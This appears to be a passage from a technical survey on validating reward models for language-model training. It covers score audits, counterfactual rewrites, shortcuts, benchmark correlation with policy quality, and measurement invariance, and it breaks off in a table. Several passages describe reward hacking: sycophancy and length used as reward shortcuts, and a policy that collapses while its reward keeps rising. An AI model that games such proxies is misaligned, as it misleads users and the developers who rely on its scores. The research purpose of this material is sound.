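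Even a good matrix depends on methods that make different mistakes. A user who doesn't notice that the formula skips some invoices will both rate the answer highly and thank the assistant, so the two signals will agree even though the answer is faulty. An accountant's check of the spreadsheet would be a better second method. The company also shouldn't require zero correlation between the traits, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right is both agreeable and helpful.

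### An audit of ArmoRM's 19 scores

Most reward models give a single number, which leaves no internal structure to examine. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 that first gives an answer 19 labelled scores for qualities such as correctness, honesty and verbosity. A small network then weights each score in the final reward based on the question. Its developers hoped that people could use these parts to see, for instance, that 60% of a high reward came from an answer's length, which requires each score to measure the quality on its label.

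One person working alone audited the 19 scores, starting with 1,600 answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two answers or, in another part of the data, the less harmful one. Of the 171 possible pairs of scores, 25 had a correlation above 0.7. The correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, 0.92 between engagement and relevance, and 0.77 between complexity and verbosity. Safety correlated with honesty at 0.86, harmlessness at 0.84 and truthfulness at 0.83. The auditor concluded that the 19 scores form roughly five groups.

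Some of this overlap is legitimate, because a correct answer is usually more helpful. Calling it a fault would require showing that the scores overlap more than careful human ratings of the same qualities do. The audit also pooled answers to different questions, so part of each correlation may come from differences between the questions rather than between competing answers to the same question.

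The auditor then tested how often each score was higher for the answer that people had chosen. To pass, a score had to be higher for the chosen answer in at least 65% of pairs, with a clearly positive and statistically significant difference. Only one of the 19 scores passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, whose subsets each test a particular ability, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, in which people rated five qualities of each answer separately. The auditor also selected HelpSteer2 pairs that differed by at least two points on one quality and by no more than one point on each of the others. The table shows how often the score for each quality was higher for the chosen answer or, in the last column, for the answer with more of that quality.

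| Score | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, overall | HelpSteer2, mainly one quality differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

According to the auditor, hh-rlhf could not show what the scores measure because its choices depend on many qualities at once. The verbosity score identified the wordier answer 95% of the time, so it does measure wordiness, but it predicted choices badly on hh-rlhf because people there often preferred the shorter answer. The helpfulness score may have fallen below 50% for a similar reason, since people choosing the less harmful answer often reject the one that helps with a dangerous request. The 800 pairs were the first in the file, not a random sample, so they could contain many such choices.

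The contrast between one pass and 18 is exaggerated, though. Four of the five overall HelpSteer2 figures in the table are below 65%, yet the audit counted those scores as passes, so it seems to have applied a looser rule there. With 800 pairs, anything above about 53.5% is better than chance. On hh-rlhf, that includes depth (61.3%), truthfulness (59.9%) and honesty (56.8%), as well as readability (71.1%), the only score that passed.

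A more serious problem is that the auditor may have attached wrong names to some of the outputs. The audit gives results for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but none of these appears in the paper by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, which lists all 19 scores. The list has two helpfulness scores, one learned from human ratings and the other from GPT-4's, and its only readability score is for computer code. Wrong names could explain why "readability" was the only score to pass on hh-rlhf and the only one to fail on the overall HelpSteer2 pairs. The names of the five scores in the table do appear in ArmoRM's list, and the result for verbosity suggests that at least that label is right.

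If the safety label is also right, some of the results the audit counted as successes show poor discriminant validity. On RewardBench, the safety score ranked the better answer higher in 87% of pairs about refusing dangerous requests and 95% of those about refusing offensive ones, but in only 60% of pairs from another set of requests that a model should decline. It also ranked the better solution to mathematics problems higher 81% of the time. Safety has little to do with mathematics, so the score probably reflects general quality. On the HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the safety score ranked the more helpful answer higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the helpfulness score. With about 200 pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but the helpfulness score should have done clearly better.

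The auditor treated HelpSteer2 as independent evidence because ArmoRM's developers had not used it, but they had trained five of the scores on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which covers the same five qualities. So the audit supports only the modest conclusion that a labelled score can look useless or excellent depending on the pairs used to test it. It can't establish whether ArmoRM's safety score measures safety. Someone would first have to repeat the audit with the labels from the paper, which should be easy because the auditor published the code.

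ArmoRM would also suit a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix. Besides its two helpfulness scores, it has a correctness score learned from human ratings and a truthfulness score learned from GPT-4's. Its developers consider correctness and truthfulness quite similar, so the matrix would have two traits, each measured by two methods. If the two helpfulness scores agreed less with each other than each did with the other score from its own source, the labels would depend more on who supplied the ratings than on the answers.

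### What a model represents and what its score uses

A reward model without labelled scores may still hold separate information about different qualities. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test for this with a benchmark called MRMBench. They keep the reward model fixed and train a simple classifier to predict a human label, such as "harmful" or "harmless", from the list of numbers the model uses to calculate its score. The six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and each has an easy version with two labels and a hard version with three.

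One of the best models, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. It was far better at recognising harmlessness (90.9% and 87.3%) than correctness (72.6% and 51.5%). No model did well on every quality. The averages may also overstate the models' ability. Five quite different models scored exactly 90.9% on the easy complexity task, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. The most likely reason is that about 91% of the test answers shared one complexity label and the classifiers chose it every time. Accuracy on such a task means little unless researchers compare it with the share of the most common label.

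Even an excellent classifier shows only that the model's internal numbers contain the information, and the final score may not depend on it. The ArmoRM audit included a similar test, which predicted from ArmoRM's internal numbers whether each of its 19 scores was above its median, with at least 73.8% accuracy. Because ArmoRM calculates each score as a weighted sum of those same numbers, the test was almost certain to succeed, and it gives no evidence that the labels are right.

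### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out what a score depends on, researchers can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one attribute of an answer, such as its length, hold the rest fixed and see whether the score changes. This gives stronger evidence than comparing long and short answers in existing data, because the long answers may also be more accurate or respond to different questions.

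Some changes are easy to make exactly. The company can delete the cheerful line of encouragement from 200 answers, score both versions, and take the average difference as the effect of the line. But changing length or tone means rewriting the whole answer, usually with a language model, and the rewriter tends to make other changes too, such as correcting the spelling, adding headings or replacing the original style with its own.

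*RATE* (2024) deals with such imperfect rewrites by rewriting them again. Suppose the interpreter gives long answers 0.5 points more than short ones, and also gives 0.3 points more to any text that the rewriter has polished. With these invented figures, a long answer would score as follows:

| Version | Length | Polished by the rewriter? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Long | No | 6.0 |
| Rewritten to be short | Short | Yes | 5.8 |
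| Rewritten again to be long | Long | Yes | 6.3 |

Comparing the original with its short version gives a length effect of only 0.2, because the polish offsets most of the loss. Starting from short originals and lengthening them would give 0.8, because the polish would add to the gain. When the two directions disagree, the rewriter is changing something besides length. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct 0.5, since both have the polish. This works only if both rewrites have the same side effects. If the second rewrite added another 0.1 points of polish, the estimate would be 0.6.

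A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains a useful explanation, so the company should also show the two rewritten versions to people. If people choose the long one 55% of the time, its real lead under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.2 points. The interpreter's lead of 0.5 is then 0.3 too large, and at β = 5 that error alone would multiply the odds of the long version by about 4.5. If people choose the long version 62% of the time, the interpreter is about right.

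These tests are also limited to the attributes researchers think of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a language model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences, and tests each explanation by changing the answers accordingly and checking whether the preferences shift. It then uses the biases it finds to rewrite losing answers, which become training data for a less biased reward model.

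### What SEAL found in hh-rlhf

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) combined a comparison of existing answers with a rewriting test. They studied two small public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier model was trained on three datasets, and the later one on the same three plus hh-rlhf. GPT-4 labelled the conversations in all 160,800 hh-rlhf pairs for 19 features. Training was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, but a model might also pick up the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident.

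The researchers estimated how many points each feature added to the reward when the others stayed the same. Harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to +2.09 in the later one, and eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the score towards the intended qualities, though eloquence still raised the reward. These are statistical associations, so an unlabelled feature that often accompanies harmlessness could account for part of its 2.09 points.

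The later model gave the higher reward to the answer people had chosen in 74% of pairs, up from 57%. It disagreed with people in the other 26%, and the earlier model had agreed with them in some of those (8% of all pairs). Some of these disagreements are not the model's mistakes, because people choose inconsistently. When the better answer leads by one point, even an interpreter that perfectly represented everyone's true preferences would match only 73% of choices. GPT-4 also rated the two answers as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it rated one answer better, its choice matched people's in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as people did, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way.

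Revel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and the later reward model share a concept of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes conflicts with the human labels. The labels on the disputed pairs may be wrong, or both models may be, since language models often make the same errors. To find out which, people would have to judge a sample of the disputed pairs again without seeing the original labels.

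For the rewriting test, another language model changed the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning. The researchers kept only cases where GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. Agreement with people was 71% on the rewritten pairs, three points lower than on the full dataset. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. If the chosen answer became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the model would switch to preferring the rejected answer rose by 12% to 13%. The effect is small, and the rewriter may have changed more than the tone. The study did not rewrite the texts a second time to control for this.

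### Shortcuts that predict real choices

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't what they want. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples. A model that uses a shortcut does well on new pairs from the same source but much worse where the correlation no longer holds.

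To see what reward models pick up from a dataset, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different parts of PRISM and another 25 on Community Alignment, a dataset in which users chose the best of four answers from a single language model. Every pair was in the training data of 20 copies and absent from that of the other five. For each pair they calculated

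memorisation = average probability of the human choice when trained on the pair − the same average when not trained on it

If the copies of the model that saw a pair give the human choice a probability of 90%, and the other copies give it 40%, memorisation is the difference, 0.5. A high value means that what the model learned from everyone else's choices favours the rejected answer, and that it got this pair right only by remembering it. The researchers labelled each answer for 84 features, added the datasets' records about users and answers, and checked which of these predicted memorisation.

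In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models were not given this information, but they could infer it from style. They learned to favour the styles of models that people usually liked, and had to memorise the cases where a usually unpopular model won. This shortcut works within PRISM because the popular models wrote better answers on average. But a policy in training is a single model, so identifying the author doesn't help compare its answers with one another. The reward models did noticeably worse when both answers came from the same model.

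The copies ranked unseen pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, but memorised many of the pairs where the shorter or simpler one had. They also generalised easily to pairs where the assistant had complied with a request, but tended to memorise those where people preferred a refusal.

In Community Alignment, memorisation was high for users with no more than a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or their topics, and concluded that the models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was collected. The same result would also appear if these users had different preferences from everyone else, which would be a real difference between people rather than an artefact.

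The models also memorised pairs where the user had a strong preference, although a good model should be able to predict those preferences from general rules. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training objective used preference strength directly. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective did not use preference strength.

The reward models had only a billion parameters. A smaller experiment on PRISM with three billion gave similar results, but neither experiment is strong evidence about the far larger models that companies use. Each estimate for unseen pairs comes from only five copies, and the links between features and memorisation are again correlations. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on users and language models that were absent from training, which a company can do without training 25 copies.

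The invented company can also split its predictor's accuracy by a suspected shortcut, such as answer length. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 75% of the test pairs, and the predictor is right about 92% of those but only 44% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is a respectable 80%, but it does worse than a coin flip when people prefer the shorter answer.

Public benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for them in RewardBench 2. In the safety questions, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal was the preferred one. Headings helped identify the preferred answer in the factual questions, as did an opening that sounded like a teacher in the mathematics questions. The search covered only the questions and answers, so it doesn't show whether reward models use these cues, but a model could do well on the safety questions by rewarding apologetic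 refusals. To rule this out, a company would have to add harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the better answer is the helpful one.

Developers have several ways to weaken a known shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change a reward model's errors on a separate benchmark, then retrains the model with weights chosen to reduce its reliance on surface cues. Ye and colleagues penalise any correlation between the score and the suspected shortcuts during training. Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's scores rose with verbosity, and subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

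adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each score so that its correlation with verbosity was zero on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. But zero is the right correlation only if wordier answers are no better on average. If the assistant's wordier answers to spreadsheet questions are more useful because they explain the formula, the adjustment would penalise good explanations. The company could test this by asking people to compare pairs of answers that differ only in length, then choose λ so that length affects the score as much as it affects people's preferences.

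## Comparing the interpreter with outside evidence

A criterion is a separate measure of the target preference that the company trusts more than the interpreter's score. For the invented assistant, it could be other users' choices between answers, a test of whether the formula works, users' verdicts a month later, or the quality of a policy trained on the scores. Each of these measures also has errors.

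### Choosing a criterion

| Criterion | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Held-out human choices | Faults that the people choosing did not notice |
| Verified correctness | Tone, clarity and any fault outside the test |
| Considered later judgments | The views of users who do not reply, and causes other than the answer |
| Quality of the trained policy | Whether a bad result came from the interpreter or from the training |

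Human choices are the easiest outside evidence to collect in bulk. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people in a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The best reward model in its results matched 66.6% of the votes, leaving out ties, and a panel of LLM judges matched 68.6%. Voters are not fully consistent, so even a perfect interpreter would not match every vote.

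Frick and colleagues' second dataset has 2,555 questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and following instructions, each with 32 answers that are automatically checked for correctness. A single language model wrote all 32 answers to a question, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which model people usually like. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that mathematics checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that tests of code are always incomplete. For example, the assistant's faulty invoice formula would pass any test in which every amount was stored as a number.

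Later judgments come closest to the company's target, the user's preference after a month, but they arrive slowly and from a biased sample. Suppose the company writes to 1,000 users, 100 of whom received a faulty formula. Half of those 100 are annoyed enough to reply, compared with one in six of the others. Of the 200 replies, 25% report a fault, although the true rate is 10%. The company could correct for this by having accountants check the spreadsheets of some users who did not reply.

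Training a policy on the interpreter and judging the result is the most direct test of how the scores will be used. It also takes a lot of compute, and Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that it can't separate faults in the reward from faults in the optimisation. Judging the trained policy also requires one of the other criteria. Several of the experiments below use a second reward model as the judge, so they show how well one interpreter can stand in for another, without involving human preferences.

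### Accuracy and regret

Because training is expensive, developers usually rely on the interpreter's accuracy on unseen pairs. Wen and colleagues asked in their subtitle whether this was "barking up the wrong tree". They trained ten reward models from the same language model and flipped a different share of the training labels for each. Each one in turn played the part of the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect interpreters of it. The researchers then calculated

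share of gain kept = (true reward after training on the interpreter − true reward of the base policy) / (true reward after training on the true reward − true reward of the base policy)

In an invented example, the base policy earns 2 points, training on the true reward raises this to 6, and training on the interpreter raises it to 5. Training on the interpreter therefore achieves 75% of the gain from training on the true reward. The missing 25% corresponds to the policy's regret.

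The experiments used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes several answers and the interpreter picks one, without further training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, changes the policy, in this case with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. The rank correlation between the interpreter's accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Interpreters with similar accuracy still produced quite different regrets.

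To see why, Wen and colleagues considered the simplest possible error, in which the score is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Each point of score gained then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward, namely the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. This fraction has the same form as reliability. The researchers relate it to accuracy on random pairs through an integral that they solve numerically, but the relation simplifies to

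true gain per point of score = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

An accuracy of 65% gives 0.21, 75% gives 0.50 and 90% gives 0.90. If all errors were independent noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the result, and more optimisation would never lower the true reward. In the experiments, some interpreters departed from the predicted relation, and with one choice of true reward, nearly all the interpreters eventually made the policy worse. That decline requires errors that favour some kinds of answer, as the assistant's decoder favours the cheerful line of encouragement.

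For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best when the test pairs set a top answer against a middling one, probably because training soon moves the policy to answers near the top. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer worked better. Testing on five answers per question instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but most of this gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for the extra human comparisons.

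### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues tested the same question with real people. They had nine popular reward models score 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 questions. For each reward model, they paired the top-scoring answer to each question with a lower-ranked one and used direct preference optimisation to train a copy of Llama on the pairs. Chatbot Arena users then compared the nine copies and three models without this training over six days in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

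The trained copies had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. One of these was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best, ahead of accuracy on the questions with verified answers. Overall, the benchmark's correlation with the scores was 0.77. Giving most weight to each reward model's weakest categories raised it to 0.80, which makes sense if a policy in training can exploit any weak area. Agreement with people's ranking of 20 language models had almost no correlation with the Arena scores, perhaps because a reward model can do well on this measure just by recognising popular models. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

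The correlation of 0.77 is based on nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers had also compared many combinations of metric and topic. The best predictor and the final outcome both came from votes on Chatbot Arena, so the correlation would be higher if its users preferred a certain style. Adjusting the Arena scores for style slightly lowered their correlations with the human-vote metrics but did not change their correlations with verified correctness.

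### What newer benchmarks found

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 questions, most of them new, and most have four answers to choose from instead of two. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average result on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills.

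Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, and benchmark accuracy was much less informative about the results. Low scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies as long as they suited the policy being trained. When the reward model came from a different line of language models than the policy, performance dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models often gave no improvement. Performance also fell when the reward model was trained on a different kind of question. They therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's base model, rather than simply download the highest-scoring model.

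The gap between the two uses is consistent with how much each can amplify a rare answer. Best-of-16 sampling can make an answer at most 16 times as frequent as in the base policy. In the earlier invented example, training at β = 5 made a one-in-a-thousand cheerful line about 130 times as frequent. An error in the scores of rare answers therefore matters much more in training.

Shang and colleagues found an even weaker relation in 2026. They trained four small language models on each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also proposed harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's current average. Training seldom makes such answers more common, so the mistake does little damage. Harm-aware accuracy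 usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4. The main experiment used ArmoRM as the true reward. ArmoRM's validity is uncertain, though Shang and colleagues report similar trends with another reward model and with a GPT judge.

A judge can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two LLM judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When the researchers used each judge to train the same policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

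The researchers then calculated the share of correct verdicts whose explanation missed the real reason. In their example, someone's presentation went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. On one benchmark the share was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This could explain the collapse, since a policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the reference explanations and also decided whether the judges' explanations matched them. A judge's written explanation also may not be what determined its verdict. Finally, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, Qwen3-8B, so Lai and colleagues' result might partly reflect the shared-lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found.

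Later benchmarks test more specific abilities. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks whether a reward model can follow one user's criteria when the answers are similar in general quality. *Personalized RewardBench* reports a much higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO. The survey also lists Long-form RewardBench, which examines how document length and error position affect the verdict.

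The invented company can reasonably use accuracy to discard poor interpreters, but accuracy is a weak basis for choosing among good ones. The company would do better to train a small trial policy on each of the two or three best interpreters, starting from its own base policy, and have accountants compare the policies' answers.

### When an item has more than one right rating

All these tests rely on each item having a single correct label. One of RewardBench 2's six categories instead uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the right answers. Human ratings also lack a single correct label when the question is vague or careful people disagree.

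*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters must choose one option although they consider several reasonable. Suppose 100 people must say whether an answer is condescending. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 choose "yes" nine times out of ten, the total is 66% "yes". If they choose "no" nine times out of ten, the total is 34% "yes", so the majority label changes even though nobody's opinion has.

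The researchers write this as

forced choices = F × (E × considered opinions)

The considered opinions are the shares of raters who would accept each set of options after careful thought. E is a table of the chances that a rater reports the wrong set by mistake, and F is a table of how raters choose one option from their set. Repeating some ratings helps to estimate E but can't reveal F, because someone who always settles a doubtful case with "yes" looks perfectly consistent. The model also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rates and settle doubtful cases the same way, which may not be true.

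Judges can settle doubtful cases differently from people, and this affects which judge looks best. In an invented example, two judges rate each of 100 answers as complete or incomplete. The right rating is clear for 60 answers. For the other 40, either rating is reasonable, and human raters who have to choose say "complete".

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings of the 60 clear answers | 50 | 60 |
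| "Complete" ratings of the 40 doubtful answers | 40 | 0 |
| Agreement with the human labels | 90% | 60% |
| Ratings that a careful person could accept | 90% | 100% |

Standard validation would select judge A, but judge B is far better if the company wants to catch every answer that a reasonable user might find incomplete. This is because judge A lets all 40 doubtful answers through and also makes ten clear mistakes.

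Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect with five commercial language models that judged the toxicity of text. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is especially contested, so the loss could be smaller for a quality such as the correctness of a formula. To avoid the problem, they suggest asking raters to mark every option they find reasonable. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

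### The dispute over users' replies

A disagreement about whether users' replies are worth learning from also centres on the choice of criterion. In their study of chat logs, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of answers that users had complained about, one from the complaint and the original exchange and the other from the original question alone. A reward model given only the question preferred the version based on the complaint in 19% of pairs. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48%, still no better than a tie.

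They then trained two small language models on the new answers and used GPT-4 to grade them. Training Mistral-7B on answers based on complaints from WildChat, one of their two collections of logs, gave better results on the short questions than training it on answers written from the question alone (6.32 compared with 5.77), but much worse results on the longer questions (31.8 compared with 51.7). Praise was unreliable too. In the other collection, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and the users were encouraging it. The decoder also added noise. In fully labelled conversations, it correctly sorted only 55% of users' turns into praise, complaint or neither.

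Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They inserted errors, such as a reversed condition in code, into good answers to 500 difficult questions and generated user complaints about them. They also took 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Two language models revised each answer with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had dealt with the issue. In a separate test, Gemini compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where Gemini had judged, in the first check, that only the revision based on the complaint solved the issue.

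| Errors | Model revising the answer | Solved without complaint | Solved with complaint | Judge chose the solved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Natural | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Natural | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

For inserted errors, the paper's main text gives somewhat lower rates for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% and 77.9%, but a similar gain. Complaints clearly helped both models. Yet the judge often chose the version that still had the problem, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that it favoured better style over corrected content. They also found that judges do worse on errors they can't repair themselves. When judging Qwen3-8B's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct version 87.7% of the time if Gemini could solve the problem without help, and 72.2% if it had needed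 the complaint. LLM judges may therefore be least reliable when a user has something to teach the model.

The evidence from natural conversations is weaker than it appears in the table. On 63 natural examples, Cohen's kappa between the automatic check and human verdicts was only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For inserted errors it was 0.81. Many of the natural cases may therefore be mislabeled as solved or unsolved, and the judge may have chosen correctly in some of them. The figures of 34% and 54% can't be taken as the judge's true accuracy.

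Even a good check can produce a large share of false cases when researchers use it to select rare ones. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 1,730 of the 2,000 inserted errors without a complaint. If the check wrongly failed 3% of those (a hypothetical rate), they would account for about 50 of the 205 cases behind the 54.6%. Human comparisons could not settle this because the annotators found the answers too long and too specialised to compare reliably.

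The two groups also studied different signals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, about 48% of the natural ones. They discarded requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan when the user had not first asked for that. Liu and colleagues did not filter complaints this way, and an answer that follows a personal request can reasonably lose when the judge sees only the original question. The rise from 19% to 48% in their results shows how much this matters.

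Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train a model on the revised answers. Their results are good evidence that complaints contain useful information, but do not show whether training on complaints produces a better policy. The invented company could test this with complaints about formulas. It would train one policy on repairs that used the complaint and another on repairs that did not, then run both policies' formulas on new spreadsheets, including some with amounts typed as text.

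## Testing whether scores mean the same across people, languages and contexts

An interpreter can agree well with outside evidence on average and still give different scores to equally satisfied people. Restaurant reviews have the same problem. Zhou, Resck and colleagues point out in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) that a restaurant with 3.5 stars on Tabelog, a Japanese review site, is often excellent, whereas one with 4.5 stars on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. Both sites might rank the same restaurants in the same order, so comparing rankings would not reveal the difference.

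The company behind the invented assistant could face this problem if it launches in Japan with a decoder trained on English replies. The problem can also arise between contexts, since satisfied users copy factual answers more often than conversational ones.

### Levels of invariance

Sühr and colleagues write Meredith's definition of measurement invariance as an equation between probability distributions. For an interpreter it becomes

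P(score ≤ s | target preference, group) = P(score ≤ s | target preference)

for every score s, every level of preference and every group. Besides people, languages and contexts, the groups can be a policy's answers before and after training.

Researchers usually test weaker versions of this property, starting from the equation

signal = intercept + slope × target preference + noise

where the slope is another name for the loading. They fit the equation to several groups together, at first letting each group have its own slopes and intercepts. They then force the slopes to be equal, and finally the intercepts too, checking each time whether the fit gets much worse.

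| Level | Claim about the interpreter | What it allows researchers to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Configural (same structure) | The same kinds of signal reflect the target preference in every group | Only which signals matter |
| Metric (same slopes) | One more point of preference raises the score equally in every group | Differences in score between answers |
| Scalar (same slopes and intercepts) | Equal preferences get equal scores on average | Average scores |

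*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that if even the configural level fails, the groups differ either in the construct itself or in the items that measure it, so comparing their scores makes no sense. With equal slopes, a one-unit increase means the same thing in every group, but *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* notes that the groups may still not share a scale.

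*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* reports a test with Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Forcing the slopes to be equal in both samples lowered an index of fit by at most 0.007, within the recommended limit of 0.01. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by 0.023 to 0.061, above that limit. The researchers could therefore compare how the traits were related in the two samples, but had to be cautious about comparing averages.

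The invented decoder that underrated curt users and overrated effusive ones also had equal slopes and unequal intercepts, so it ranked answers correctly only among users of the same type. Unequal intercepts also cause harm when the company keeps only answers above a fixed score.

Meredith's definition is stricter than all three levels because it also requires the noise in the scores to be the same across groups. If Japanese replies were vaguer than English ones, the scores could be right on average in both languages but less reliable in Japanese.

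### A test for differential item functioning

Invariance can fail for one item and hold for the rest. An item can be as small as a phrase, but whole questions are easier to test because the company can put the same question to both groups. Suppose it has 100 spreadsheet questions in English and in professional Japanese translations, each with several answers of different quality. Users reply in their own language, and the decoder scores the replies. The company could then test for differential item functioning as follows:

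1. It chooses 20 questions as anchors, such as how to add up a column, for which bilingual reviewers expect language to make no difference. These reveal whether the decoder scores one language higher across the board.
2. It asks accountants to run every formula on test spreadsheets and rate the result from 0 to 5, without seeing the replies or the scores. It can then compare replies to answers of equal quality.
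3. It regresses the score on quality, language and the product of the two, first for the anchors and then for each remaining question.
4. It flags the questions whose results differ from those of the anchors by more than chance would explain.
5. It reads the answers and replies for the flagged questions to find out why.

The regression in the third step is

score = a + b × quality + c × language + d × quality × language

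where language is 0 for English and 1 for Japanese. If c is not zero, the decoder adds or subtracts a constant amount for Japanese replies. If d is not zero, the score rises more or less steeply with quality in Japanese. Testing 80 questions at the usual 5% level would flag about four by chance, so the company also needs to correct for the number of tests.

For choices between two answers, the company replaces the score with the log-odds that the decoder scores answer A above answer B, and quality with the quality gap between them. Log-odds are the logarithm of one probability divided by the other, and under the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference in scores. Suppose the slope is 1.2 in English and the interaction d is −0.6, which makes the slope 0.6 in Japanese. With a quality gap of 1, the chance of choosing the better answer is

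English: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) = 77%

Japanese: 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6)) = 65%

The table extends this invented example to other gaps.

| Quality gap | Better answer chosen, English | Better answer chosen, Japanese |
|---|---|---|
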